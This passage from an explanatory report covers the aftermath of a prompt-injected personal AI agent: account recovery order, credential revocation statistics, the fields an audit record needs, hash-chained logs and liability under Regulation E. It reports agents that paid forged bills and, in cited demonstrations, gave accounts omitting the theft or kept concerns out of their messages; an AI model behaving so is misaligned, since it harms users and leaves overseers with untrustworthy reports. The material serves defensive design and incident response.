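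The order of Dana's repairs matters, and she should make them from a device that the agent does not control. If she changes her mailbox password while the attacker's recovery address is still on the account, the attacker can reset the new password. A remaining forwarding rule would send the attacker reset links for her other accounts. She should therefore disconnect the agent, correct the recovery details, and delete unfamiliar rules before she changes the password and ends all sessions. She can then move on to the accounts that rely on the mailbox. CAEP could report a new passkey to other services, but none of its eight message types covers a forwarding rule or a new collaborator.

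### How well organizations revoke access

The best measurement of revocation in practice covers leaked secrets in general. GitGuardian rechecked credentials it had found in public code and confirmed as valid in 2022, and 64% still worked in January 2026. Its figure for credentials found in 2025 is 77%. If the two groups are comparable, most owners who don't revoke a leaked credential in the first months never do. GitGuardian attributes this partly to fear of breaking programs that depend on the credential. Dana can disconnect an app more easily, but only if she knows something is wrong.

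Agents' own credentials appear in such leaks too. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol and confirmed that 2,117 were valid.

Figures on how fast companies can cut off an agent come from surveys, mostly paid for by companies that sell products to address the problem. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), 26% of organizations said they could revoke an agent's access within minutes, while 5% said they could not identify or stop a rogue AI. Among the organizations Okta classed as advanced, half said they could revoke access within minutes, but nobody checked any of these answers with a drill.

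An organization also cannot revoke an agent that it doesn't know about. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) suggests that most organizations have such agents. Token Security commissioned the survey, which had 418 responses, according to *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026). SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that a smaller share, 47%, cannot reliably list all their agents. In a survey with the identity company Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance found that only 21% of organizations keep a real-time list, and that 28% can reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system everywhere they operate.

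The exact percentages are not very reliable. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 47% of respondents had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The Token Security survey, published five days later, reports 65% with an agent-related incident. The samples and the definition of an incident probably differ. Both surveys found that many companies lack a complete list of their agents, which they need in order to revoke access quickly.

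### What a useful record contains

To reconstruct an incident, an investigator needs to connect each action to the reason for it. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) warns that ordinary debugging logs make a compromise harder to contain, because they lack the evidence needed to trace how control passed from a piece of content to a tool. For Dana's payment, a record would need at least five things besides the time, the amount and the recipient:

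| Part of the record | In Dana's case | Existing standard or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| User | Dana | The subject claim in RFC 8693 |
| Agent | Her bill-paying agent | The actor claim in RFC 8693 |
| Task | "Pay this month's electricity bill" | AP2's mandates, for purchases only |
| Content that prompted the action | The email containing the forged bill | PROV-AGENT |
| Authority used | The token's identifier and scopes, and any approval | RFC 7662 can return the identifier and scopes |

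PROV-AGENT is a research proposal that *Operational Identity* (2026) describes as extending PROV, a W3C standard for recording where data came from, to include an agent's prompts, responses and decisions. Another proposal, *Agent Authenticator* (2026), would tie every action to the credential the agent used and the person who authorized it. No finished standard in the table covers all five parts.

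Companies are most likely to leave out the prompting content, which may be the most useful part of the record. If the record identifies the forged email, the company behind the agent can search for other users who received it. But storing every email in a log would create a new target for thieves. The log could instead hold the message's identifier and a hash of its text. An investigator could then confirm that a saved copy matches what the agent read, but could not recover the text if the attacker had deleted every copy.

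The log should also include refused requests, because they may be the first sign of an attack. The OpenPort specification from Zhu and colleagues requires an entry for every call that the gateway allows, denies or fails to complete, including calls it denies because the credential was revoked. It forbids putting bearer tokens in the log, where anyone who read them could use them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers record inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, and give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. When several agents share a task, it makes the operator of the coordinating system responsible for keeping the records consistent. But if Dana connects agents from two companies herself, neither company is clearly that operator.

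### Logs that show only the user

When the agent impersonates Dana, the bank's log may show only that Dana paid $120 to a new account. The entry would look the same whether the payment was made by Dana, her deceived agent, or a thief using her cookie, and each case calls for a different response. The bank also cannot pick out the agent's other payments, so Dana would have to go through her whole history and work out from memory which ones she made herself.

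Cloud Security Alliance's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026) reports that 68% of organizations cannot clearly tell what an agent did from what a person did. The figure apparently comes from a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals that Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* describes. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, hosts another Cloud Security Alliance report on the subject, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026).

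### Why the agent's own account is poor evidence

If Dana asks her agent what happened, its answer may be unreliable because it comes from the same model the attacker deceived. The model writes the answer from whatever is in its context, which includes the attacker's instructions and may no longer include the relevant part. In Zenity's demonstrations, Comet and Claude both reported accurately on the task their user had set but left out the theft.

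The model's private reasoning is worth keeping because it can help an investigator decide where to look. ScamWorld's agents often noted concerns in their reasoning that they did not mention in their messages. However, only a record from software outside the model can establish which calls the agent made.

Such a record also has to resist tampering. One method is a chain of hashes. For each entry, the logging software computes

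hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ),

where H is a hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous result. If someone alters or deletes an old entry, every later hash changes. An attacker who controls the logging machine could recompute the whole chain, so somebody else needs to hold a recent hash for comparison. Even an intact chain proves only that nobody changed the entries after the software wrote them.

### Who bears the loss

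In the United States, Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It treats a transfer as unauthorized if someone else started it without the consumer's actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. In a dispute, the bank has to show that the transfer was authorized. But if the consumer gave another person the means of access, that person's transfers generally count as authorized until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized.

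How this applies to a deceived agent is unsettled, as is whether software can count as a "person" here. Otsuka and colleagues found in April that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. Dana would have a fairly strong case that a payment was unauthorized if a thief had made it with her disclosed password. But if her own agent paid the forged bill, the bank could reply that she had given the agent access so it could pay bills.

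A good record, like a signed mandate, could help either side. It could show that Dana had limited the agent to her real supplier, or that she had approved the attacker's account number. Credit card rules cap a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, but whether a use counts as unauthorized depends partly on whether the person using the card appeared to have authority, so similar evidence would matter.

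Dana should also report the payment promptly, since her protection under Regulation E can shrink if she waits, especially more than 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the payment. She should tell the bank that the agent is no longer authorized to make payments, because disconnecting it in an app may not count as notice.
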